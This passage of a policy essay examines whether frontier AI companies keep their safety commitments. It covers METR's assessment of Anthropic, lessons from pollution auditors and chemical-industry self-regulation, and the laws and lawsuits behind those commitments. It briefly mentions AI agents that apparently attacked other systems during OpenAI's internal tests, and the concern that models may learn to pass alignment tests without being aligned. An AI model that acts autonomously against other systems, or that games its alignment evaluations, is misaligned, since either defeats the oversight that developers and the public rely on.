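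In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) raised a more serious concern. It agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains how Anthropic's public and private accounts of its research speed-up differed. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The figure matters because it helps determine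 which of Anthropic's commitments apply, since a doubling of progress is part of the company's test for its automated research threshold.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR also made its own estimate, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. METR concluded that by October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the staff would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

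Nobody outside Anthropic can properly check how much AI is speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. This is a fair concern, since publishing a method for speeding up research could increase *a* for the whole industry. But it also gives the company a reason to redact almost anything about its fastest work, where the danger is likely to be greatest. Sam McCandlish, now the Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions but acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check.

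METR had also planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR reached any conclusion. This limit got less attention, though an applicant who wants to know whether safety teams get the chips they need would have found the check more useful than the estimate of speed.

### Whether METR can check a company

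Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

The last of these objections is the strongest. A bank supervisor has legal authority, whereas METR works at a developer's invitation. METR once took a similar view, writing in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

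On independence, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. During the November assessment, one team member was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and received and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. In a field this small, many of the people who understand the models have friends at the companies or might want to work there, and disclosure helps but does not remove the influence of these ties.

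Legal power wouldn't remove this deference either. Carmen Segarra, whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had placed at Goldman Sachs, said she lost her job in 2012 for refusing to soften a finding about how the bank handled conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied her account of the dismissal. In 2014, ProPublica reported on meetings she had secretly recorded, in which her colleagues seemed reluctant to confront Goldman. Whoever was right about the dismissal, the recordings are a reason to expect some deference from anyone who works every day inside the company they examine.

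Even so, Gyges is too dismissive. METR publicly said, contrary to Anthropic's published account, that the company may have crossed a threshold. An evaluator that existed only to provide reassurance would not have done that. Outside testers also found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents in 2026, and the company then expanded that monitoring.

Evaluators mostly raise the chance that somebody sees the danger. Suppose each of the three chances in the holding probability is 60 per cent, so that *q* is about 22 per cent. If evaluators raise the first chance alone to 90 per cent, *q* rises to about 32 per cent. If a committee with the power to hold a decision in place also raises the third to 90 per cent, *q* reaches about 49 per cent. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology made much the same point to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still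 don't solve*. She thinks outside testers can find faults but can't change a company's behaviour without other tools, such as a requirement to fix what they find.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on how to make outside auditors honest comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. The state required many polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high readings could expect to lose the client.

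Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The trial lasted two years and covered 473 plants. A random draw put 233 of them under the new rules, while the rest went on hiring auditors as before. The new rules changed four things:

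- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee, so the plant had no say in it.
- Engineers from independent technical colleges returned to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements, which the researchers called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

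Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. The back-checks put the true share at 59 per cent. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that auditors often wrote down a number that would let the plant pass.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as legal. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully for plants under the new rules, so their honesty evidently depended on who paid them and whether anyone would check their work.

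The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would move a typical plant from the 50th percentile of emissions to about the 42nd. The heaviest polluters made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closure, for them.

In a companion experiment, published in 2018 as *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, the same four researchers and the regulator doubled the rate of government inspections for some plants. The extra inspections barely improved compliance, and did much less than better information had done. They were random, and found fewer extreme offenders than the inspections the regulator chose for itself.

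### What carries over to AI

The finding about incentives probably applies to AI evaluators too. Anthropic chooses its evaluators, decides what they may see and can end the arrangement, much as a plant in Gujarat could drop an auditor. METR takes no fee, so central payment alone would change little in its case. But it needs access to companies to do its work, and it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access. A regulator who wanted the benefits of the Gujarat system would therefore have to guarantee evaluators access as well as payment, and take the choice of evaluator away from the developer.

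Back-checks could be used here too, with a second team receiving the same private evidence as the first and repeating a random fifth of its analysis. If the first team had shaded five conclusions in the company's favour, the second would have about a 67 per cent chance of examining at least one of them (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). The second team could also review redactions, since it would know what had been removed.

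Random assignment is harder in AI than it was in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and many auditors who could all take the same readings. Only a handful of developers work at the frontier, and few outsiders have the skills to examine them. A regulator could still rotate evaluators every year or two, but each new team would have to learn the company's systems from the beginning. Developers would also have good reason to worry about an evaluator who had spent the previous year examining a rival.

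Enforcement also differs. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant, so an honest reading had consequences. If nobody can act on an AI evaluator's findings, honest evaluation may not change the company's behaviour.

The biggest difference is that particulates are easier to measure. They have a legal limit, and two competent engineers with the same instrument will get similar answers. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. It is also hard to tell whether training has merely taught a model to do well on the alignment tests. She worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" implies more than the science can yet support. A back-check can catch an evaluator who shades a result, but it won't reveal a flaw in a test that both teams use.

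## Checking what a broken commitment costs

An outside evaluator can prove that a company broke a promise and still change nothing, because the breach may have earned the company more than it cost. A company that cared only about money would keep a promise when

*G* < *d* × *F* + *L*

Here *G* is what the company would gain by breaking the promise, *d* is the chance that somebody proves the breach and punishes it, *F* is the penalty, and *L* is what the company would lose from the breach even if nobody punished it. Managers usually care about other things too, but a promise that fails this test depends on their goodwill just when the company would give up the most by keeping it.

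### Responsible Care

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation. The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. Members were supposed to keep reducing waste, for example, but a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. Each company graded itself every year. When King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

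The study used the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. It weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production. Companies that joined the program tended to be dirtier than similar companies that didn't, and after joining they improved no faster than the others.

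Members improved more slowly in the simpler comparisons, but this result was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. The evidence that the programme didn't help is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm. The whole industry's emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could have pointed to real progress that it would probably have made without the programme.

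Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants until 2001. They accounted for dirtier companies being more likely to join by using facts that predict membership but shouldn't otherwise affect pollution, such as whether a company belonged to the trade association before the programme existed. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent, about as much as the average plant cut in four years.

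The same two researchers found a very different effect on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. A second method also found a reduction, but of only 0.66 accidents, or roughly 15 per cent on the same baseline.

One possible explanation is that *L* is much larger for accidents. An explosion kills a company's own workers and wrecks its equipment, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If this carries over to AI, promises to protect a model's weights should hold fairly well, since a theft hurts the developer too. Keeping a promise to stop training mostly protects outsiders and lets rivals catch up. Someone judging a capabilities job should therefore be cautious about treating a good security record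 as evidence that the company would halt a training run.

### What outside certification added

Before 2005, outsiders had trouble checking whether members did what they promised. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that in 1992 campaigners contacted 192 member plants with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. About 19 plants answered all nine.

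From 2005, every member had to get an outside body to certify its management practices and renew the certificate every three years. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared member and non-member plants before and after the change, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

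Certification might have had small effects that these studies missed, and the 2014 draft suggests that members had already made the easier safety improvements. Still, the results give little reason to expect that audits alone will make AI commitments hold. A certifier can confirm that a company follows its own procedures even if those procedures allow a lot of pollution.

King has since argued, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes combine impartial checks with outside coercion. The American nuclear industry's scheme had both. Its inspectors twice gave the government regulator their assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Responsible Care added impartial checks in 2005 but had no comparable regulator backing it.

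A programme can also protect reputations without changing behaviour. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to other companies after the industry set up its programme. The change may have been a fair response to fewer accidents. But if the programme itself reassures outsiders, a broken promise harms the industry less, and *L* falls.

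### Which companies kept their word

The US Environmental Protection Agency has a policy of reducing penalties for companies that look for, report and fix their own violations. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to find out which ones kept their promises to police themselves.

Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to if they had promised under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record of obeying the law. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can build on a company's existing willingness to comply, but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

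The findings about threats and surveillance can be reconciled if a company under threat promises whatever will end the threat, while a company under steady surveillance knows that someone will check later. In that case, promises that AI developers made during a scandal deserve less trust than those they made in a quiet year, unless the scrutiny continues.

### Where AI differs

The chemical studies could draw on thousands of plants, frequent accidents and legally required emissions data. AI has only a few frontier developers, and the harms that matter most are rare and enormous. Suppose six developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 55 per cent. If their commitments halved the risk, that chance would rise to 74 per cent. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence that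 the commitments worked.

A penalty imposed after a catastrophe would also come too late. Penalties for AI developers therefore have to apply to missed precautions, even when nobody has been hurt. The small number of developers helps, because a regulator can watch six companies much more closely than 1,500.

### What the law can take from a developer

Several laws now stand behind AI commitments, and they differ mostly in how much a developer can lose.

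| Source of pressure | Duty | Main penalty | Whistleblower protection | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | Covers staff who handle serious risks | California is suing OpenAI, with deception and public nuisance as the main publicised claims |
| New York's RAISE Act | Broadly similar | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Left to general state labour law | Duties begin in January 2027 |
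| EU AI Act and code of practice | Assess and reduce the most serious risks | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | EU whistleblower directive | Enforcement powers began in August |
| US consumer-protection law | Don't mislead customers | Usually an order first, then fines for breaching it | None in the main federal statute | Subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI |
| US export controls | Obey government limits on who may receive a technology | Fines, and prison for wilful breaches | None specific to AI | Anthropic withdrew two models for 19 days |
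| White House accord | Internal controls and outside evaluation | None announced | None beyond existing law | Six companies signed |

The EU penalty is the only one in the table that grows with the size of the company. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, the company would earn $1 million in about 26 minutes, while 3 per cent of a year's revenue would be $600 million.

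Suppose a company of that size could release a model six weeks early by breaking a promise, and the model would add 10 per cent to its revenue during those weeks. The company would gain about $230 million. If there were a 50 per cent chance of punishment, and the breach had no other consequences for the company, the penalty would have to exceed $460 million to deter it. The largest EU fine would be enough, but fines under SB 53 would reach that level only with more than 460 separate violations.

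A company can face that fine without signing the EU code, because the duties come from the AI Act. The European Commission can also restrict a model or order a company to withdraw it from the European market. These powers are only a few months old, so it is hard to estimate how likely the Commission is to use them against a large American developer.

### California's law and the case against OpenAI

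SB 53 makes it a violation for a large developer to break its own framework, so the state can act before anybody gets hurt. But only the attorney general can seek penalties, which makes *d* depend heavily on one elected official's priorities and staff.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and let developers keep their assessments of internal models out of public view, provided that they send confidential summaries to the state's emergency services office. In the example above, even the original $10 million maximum would have been far too small.

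California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026, after a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes the suit's two main themes as deceptive safety claims and public nuisance, a legal concept that covers unreasonable threats to public safety.

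A consumer protection claim or a nuisance claim could cost OpenAI more than a breach of SB 53. California's consumer laws allow penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count each misleading communication separately. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh. A nuisance claim could also cover dangerous internal tests that a company's framework didn't mention. No court has yet decided whether either claim works against an AI developer.

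OpenAI faces a private class action over the same attack. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the plaintiffs rely on California's computer crime law and argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying its agents acted autonomously. If that argument succeeds, developers will have a stronger financial reason to monitor agents during tests, whatever their frameworks require.

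### What the law does for a worried engineer

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester clearly qualifies, but a pretraining engineer might not. An embedded evaluator doesn't work for the developer, so probably has no protection under the act.

To be protected, a covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities endanger public health or safety, or that the developer has broken the act, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Her belief doesn't have to be correct. The act protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, and bars contracts that would prevent them. It doesn't offer the same protection to someone who goes straight to a journalist or posts her concerns online.

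According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, update the person who made a report each month on its status, and brief officers and directors every quarter. Under Anthropic's policy, a complaint may go to an executive who approved the decision in question. The quarterly briefings partly address this weakness by making it harder for that executive to keep the complaint from the board.

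If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. Once she shows that her report contributed to the retaliation, the company has to prove that it would have treated her the same way even without the report. However, Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025) notes that the act limits relief to court orders and legal fees. An engineer who lost several million dollars in shares would have to sue under another law to recover them.

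She might also use other laws. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report conduct they reasonably believe is illegal, whether or not their job involves safety. Anthropic's stock market listing in November also brought it under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law that protects staff of listed companies who report suspected fraud on shareholders. A false safety claim in a company filing might count as such fraud if it mattered to investors. The Act's remedies include reinstatement and back pay. Someone who thinks a lawful, honestly described training run is too dangerous has much less protection under either law.

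### Deceptive claims and the FTC

American consumer-protection law can apply to promises that a company leaves out of its legal compliance documents. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose public statements are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions. A voluntary framework or a chief executive's essay could contain such a statement.

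The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The inquiry had begun that summer. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. The subpoenas make it more likely that somebody will compare the companies' public promises with their internal records, though they don't mean that either company broke the law.

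The penalty for a first deception is often only an order to stop, but a company that breaches the order can face very large fines. Facebook agreed to an FTC order on privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated the order. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be an order to follow specified safety practices, and breaking that order would cost far more than breaking the original promise.

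This law works best against clear statements of fact. If a company says it monitors every training run but doesn't, the FTC has a specific claim it can try to disprove. It probably has no case against a company that says it strives to lead the industry. A company can also avoid deception by announcing that it has dropped a commitment, as Anthropic did with its promise to stop.

### Export controls in June 2026

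The harshest known government action against a frontier developer in 2026 had little to do with the developer's commitments. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, then let them return on July 1. Earlier in June, an executive order had called for a voluntary system of government access to models before release, while stating that the system was not a licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the system became a licensing requirement in practice.

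If those two models brought in even a tenth of Anthropic's revenue, 19 days without them would have cost about $100 million at the revenue rate Gallagher gives. That is a hundred times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. But a penalty strengthens a commitment only if the company can avoid the penalty by keeping the commitment. Officials who can withdraw a model at their discretion may do so for reasons unrelated to its developer's framework. That power might still make companies more cautious in general, or it might lead them to spend more time pleasing the administration.

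The draft federal bill that Calvin criticised would have limited such powers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the Commerce Department would have needed a court's approval to block a model. The danger had to be imminent and involve more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Requiring a judge's approval protects companies from arbitrary decisions, but it could be slow when a model is already attacking other systems.

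The draft would have overridden state rules on disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation. Under the draft, evaluators could have certified themselves and taken payment from the companies they examined. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding check at the lowest price, much as the old payment system rewarded lenient pollution auditors in Gujarat. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrode state laws.

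### The White House accord

In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, to give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking other systems, and to accept outside evaluation. An independent committee of each company's board would review reports on the company's progress.

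President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but left out the FTC, which was already investigating two of the signatories.

Like the early version of Responsible Care, the accord commits an industry under public pressure to broad management duties without penalties. It does include outside evaluation from the start, which the chemical industry took more than a decade to require, but certification without coercion seems to have changed little in that industry. The companies also signed after a summer of security incidents and while Congress was demanding action, and Short and Toffel's results suggest that companies are less likely to follow through under such conditions.

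Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the accord as a start, and for now it adds little to *q* on its own. It could add more if companies repeat its terms to customers or investors, since a false statement might then break existing law. The accord's board committees could also give a regulator specific people to question.

### Whether enforcement produces weaker promises

A law that punishes a company for breaking its own written commitments gives the company a reason to commit to less. Gallagher, who works for The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, thinks this has already happened with Anthropic's separate compliance framework. She says the framework sorts risks into tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. An auditor could truthfully report that Anthropic had followed the framework without learning much about how safe its models were.

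The separate document is good evidence for the objection. The weakening of the Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 is much poorer evidence, because Anthropic had already kept that policy out of the document it wrote for SB 53. Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different reason for the change. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". That pressure came from the commercial cost of slowing down and would have existed without any state law. Responsible Care's terms were also vague for years when nobody could fine a company for breaking them.

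Even if a law weakens the text of a commitment, it may still reduce risk. The expected reduction is *q* × *e*, the chance that the company keeps the commitment multiplied by how much risk the commitment removes if kept. Suppose a voluntary promise has a 30 per cent chance of being kept, and a law raises this to 90 per cent. The law could then cut *e* by up to two-thirds without leaving the public worse off. If the law raised the chance only to 35 per cent, a cut of more than about 14 per cent would leave the public worse off.

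SB 53 may be closer to the second case for a company with billions in revenue. A fine too small to change the company's behaviour could still change the text of its commitments, because lawyers tend to remove risky wording whatever the size of the fine, while the people under pressure to release a model may simply accept the fine as a cost. I am therefore not fully convinced by the objection that a fine too small to change behaviour should also be too small to change the text.

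Gallagher says that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement didn't apply. If ambiguity proves to be a good defence in court, companies will have a reason to make their commitments more ambiguous.

A law can reduce the incentive by setting a minimum that companies can't avoid through the wording of their own commitments. Gallagher's model is accounting, where an independent body writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. The analyst Dean Ball has defended SB 53's lack of detailed requirements, arguing that AI changes too quickly for officials to know the best standards. Gallagher accepts that officials shouldn't write the technical rules, but thinks companies shouldn't write them either. She prefers a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, in which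 the government sets the outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways of achieving them. Those bodies would need protection from the same pressure to compete by being lenient that Bullock fears among evaluators.

A smaller change would avoid most of Ball's objection. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law could instead keep the old commitment in force for 90 days after the developer announces a weaker one. Officials wouldn't have to choose any technical standard, and a developer couldn't drop a commitment as soon as it became hard to keep.

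## Checking which commitments were kept, weakened or broken

When the penalties for breaking a commitment are small, the best guide to whether a company will keep its next one is whether it kept earlier ones. Outsiders struggle to compile that record. Bengio and colleagues point out that most safety frameworks are recent, that companies publish little about how they follow them, and that no standard outside audit exists. Most researchers have therefore relied on what the companies publish.

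### The 2023 White House commitments

The largest study of whether AI companies kept their commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It covers the eight voluntary commitments that fifteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and that Apple joined in July 2024. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and looked for evidence that each company had satisfied each indicator by December 31, 2024. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

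Wang and colleagues report an average score of 52 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13. The companies did much worse on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. No company met more than two of the three indicators in that area.

These scores measure public disclosure rather than conduct. The researchers counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published, but just one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company that protected its model weights very well but didn't disclose how could score zero on weight security. It might have a good reason not to disclose this, since a detailed account of its defences could help a thief.

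Some of the high scores are also hard to interpret. The average for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92 per cent, partly because half of the companies made no such models and passed automatically. Meta earned its child protection point by working with two child safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. Wang and colleagues chose to give credit for constructive steps even when a company also did something that undermined those steps.

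The differences between indicators are more informative than the ranking. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection showed that their trust and safety teams had real authority. Companies seem to have been most willing to document what helped them sell, since reports of a model's capabilities also advertise it. The study can't show whether the promise changed any company's behavior, and it recommends that future signatories publish a report on this within six months.

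### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers fewer companies but more of what they do. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators, and the published grades are averages. The table shows the overall grade and three of the six areas. "Existential safety" refers to a company's plans for controlling AI powerful enough to threaten humanity.

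| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | C- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached certain red lines. Some of them now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. These four companies have the highest grades, and Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth since the previous edition. A company can evidently withdraw its most important pledge and still come first, because the overall grade also covers research, openness and present-day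 harms. The overall grade is therefore of little use to an applicant who wants to know whether a company keeps its promises.

The grades have other limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the four lowest-ranked companies, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, didn't answer the institute's survey, so some of their low marks may reflect missing information. The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its experts share its concern about such risk. Mistral complained that the method penalises companies whose models anyone can download and modify.

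The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so the grades don't reflect the pauses later in the year. One of its recommendations was that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before staff used a model widely, not afterwards. That advice looks good in hindsight, because the Hugging Face attack in July happened during internal tests.

### Edits that companies didn't announce

Checking whether promises last requires comparing old versions of a company's policies with new ones. The Midas Project keeps a public log of edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. It also tracks whether companies meet their deadlines. In February 2025, xAI published a draft safety framework and promised a revised version within three months. The Midas Project pointed out in May that the deadline had passed, and xAI published the revision in August.

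*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced individual commitments through twelve revisions by the seven companies that had published more than one version. When an existing commitment changed in substance, it became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document 75 per cent of the time.

That figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If each of them counts as a strengthening, the weakened share falls to about 48 per cent, so the frameworks weren't simply shrinking. But counting this way assumes that a new duty to publish a report makes up for losing an old duty to stop training, and for someone considering a capabilities job it clearly doesn't.

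Companies were also less likely to disclose clearly that they had weakened a commitment than that they had strengthened one. Zhu compared each change with the company's own account of the revision, where there was one, and found that companies had not clearly identified 70 per cent of the weakenings, compared with 52 per cent of the strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for example, once used a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of progress to illustrate a threshold for AI research. It later removed the number and the dates, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI had committed to keep enabling outside research and government access, but changed this to something it may do at its discretion. None of the twelve items in its list of changes mentioned this. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

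Zhu used AI models for much of the coding, and no second person checked it independently. The models were all versions of Claude, whose maker is one of the companies in the study. Their results matched closely on what had changed, but less closely on whether a company had announced the change, so the 75 per cent figure is more reliable than the 70 per cent one.

### Counting only the costly promises

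None of these projects gives an applicant quite what she needs, which is a record of what one company did when keeping a promise was expensive. She can put together a rough one herself:

1. List the promises that have come due, because a date has arrived or the triggering event has happened.
2. Estimate what each one cost to keep in revenue, lead over rivals or staff time.
3. Check whether the company rewrote the promise shortly before it came due.
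4. Ask whether a government or a customer would have forced the same action anyway.
5. Set the cheap promises aside and count the rest.

Suppose 20 of a company's promises have come due, and it kept all 15 that were easy to keep but only two of the five that were hard to keep. It can truthfully advertise that it kept 85 per cent of its promises, but the relevant figure for *q* is 40 per cent, which is based on only five cases.

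A company's record can also look better than it otherwise would if it is checked before the most expensive commitments apply. In 2025, Amodei said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that Anthropic's commitments had "held up pretty well" so far (transcript of *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). At the time, Anthropic placed its models at the second of its safety levels, meaning that their risks were comparable to those of other technologies. The expensive safeguards started at the third level, which no model had reached, so the promises Anthropic had kept did not yet include the most expensive ones.

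That changed in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the third level's safeguards. About a week earlier, it had narrowed that level's security standard, which no longer required protection against theft by insiders who already had access to the systems that handle the weights. This promise is probably best recorded as "costly and partly kept".

In the same conversation, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed its first version of Claude by about six months, shortly before ChatGPT came out. This may have been one of the company's most expensive decisions. Anthropic had not yet published a safety framework, so the delay is evidence that it was willing to be careful, but it doesn't show whether the company keeps its commitments.

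### The lists of Nathan Calvin and Dario Amodei

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin published a list of nine things Anthropic had done over the previous year that made him doubt what kind of company it was. Calvin is chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, whose president was one of the seven experts behind the AI Safety Index. He was unhappy with how Anthropic had responded to criticism of its leaked draft bill. According to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), Amodei replied on October 21 with nine decisions from the same period that he said had hurt the company commercially but made AI safer.

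Mowshowitz sets out both lists. The table sorts all eighteen items by whether they involved a real cost and what Anthropic did about it.

| | Amodei's items | Calvin's items |
|---|---|---|
| Costly and kept | Strict biological safeguards; holding back Mythos; limits on military use; refusing companies controlled from China; a 5 per cent stock contribution to a public benefit fund | None |
| Costly and dropped or bent | None | Dropping the unilateral promise to stop; the draft federal bill |
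| Cheap, or good for business anyway | Supporting SB 53; supporting export controls; a policy essay; detailed reports on models and risks | None |
| Not a promise that came due | None | An in-house chip team; $500 billion of computing deals; letting Claude lead 26 per cent of AI development tasks; heavy spending on automating research; a weaker compliance framework; a letter to Congress that it later withdrew in part; the remark about second place |

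Amodei would probably object to the third row. He says that Anthropic backed SB 53 when regulation was very unpopular and supporting it was politically dangerous. But Anthropic already published a framework, and the law's largest fine is trivial for a company of its size. Export controls hold back its Chinese competitors, so supporting them may well help it commercially. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's decisions involved substantial sacrifice, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced the decision, not always in ways the public could see.

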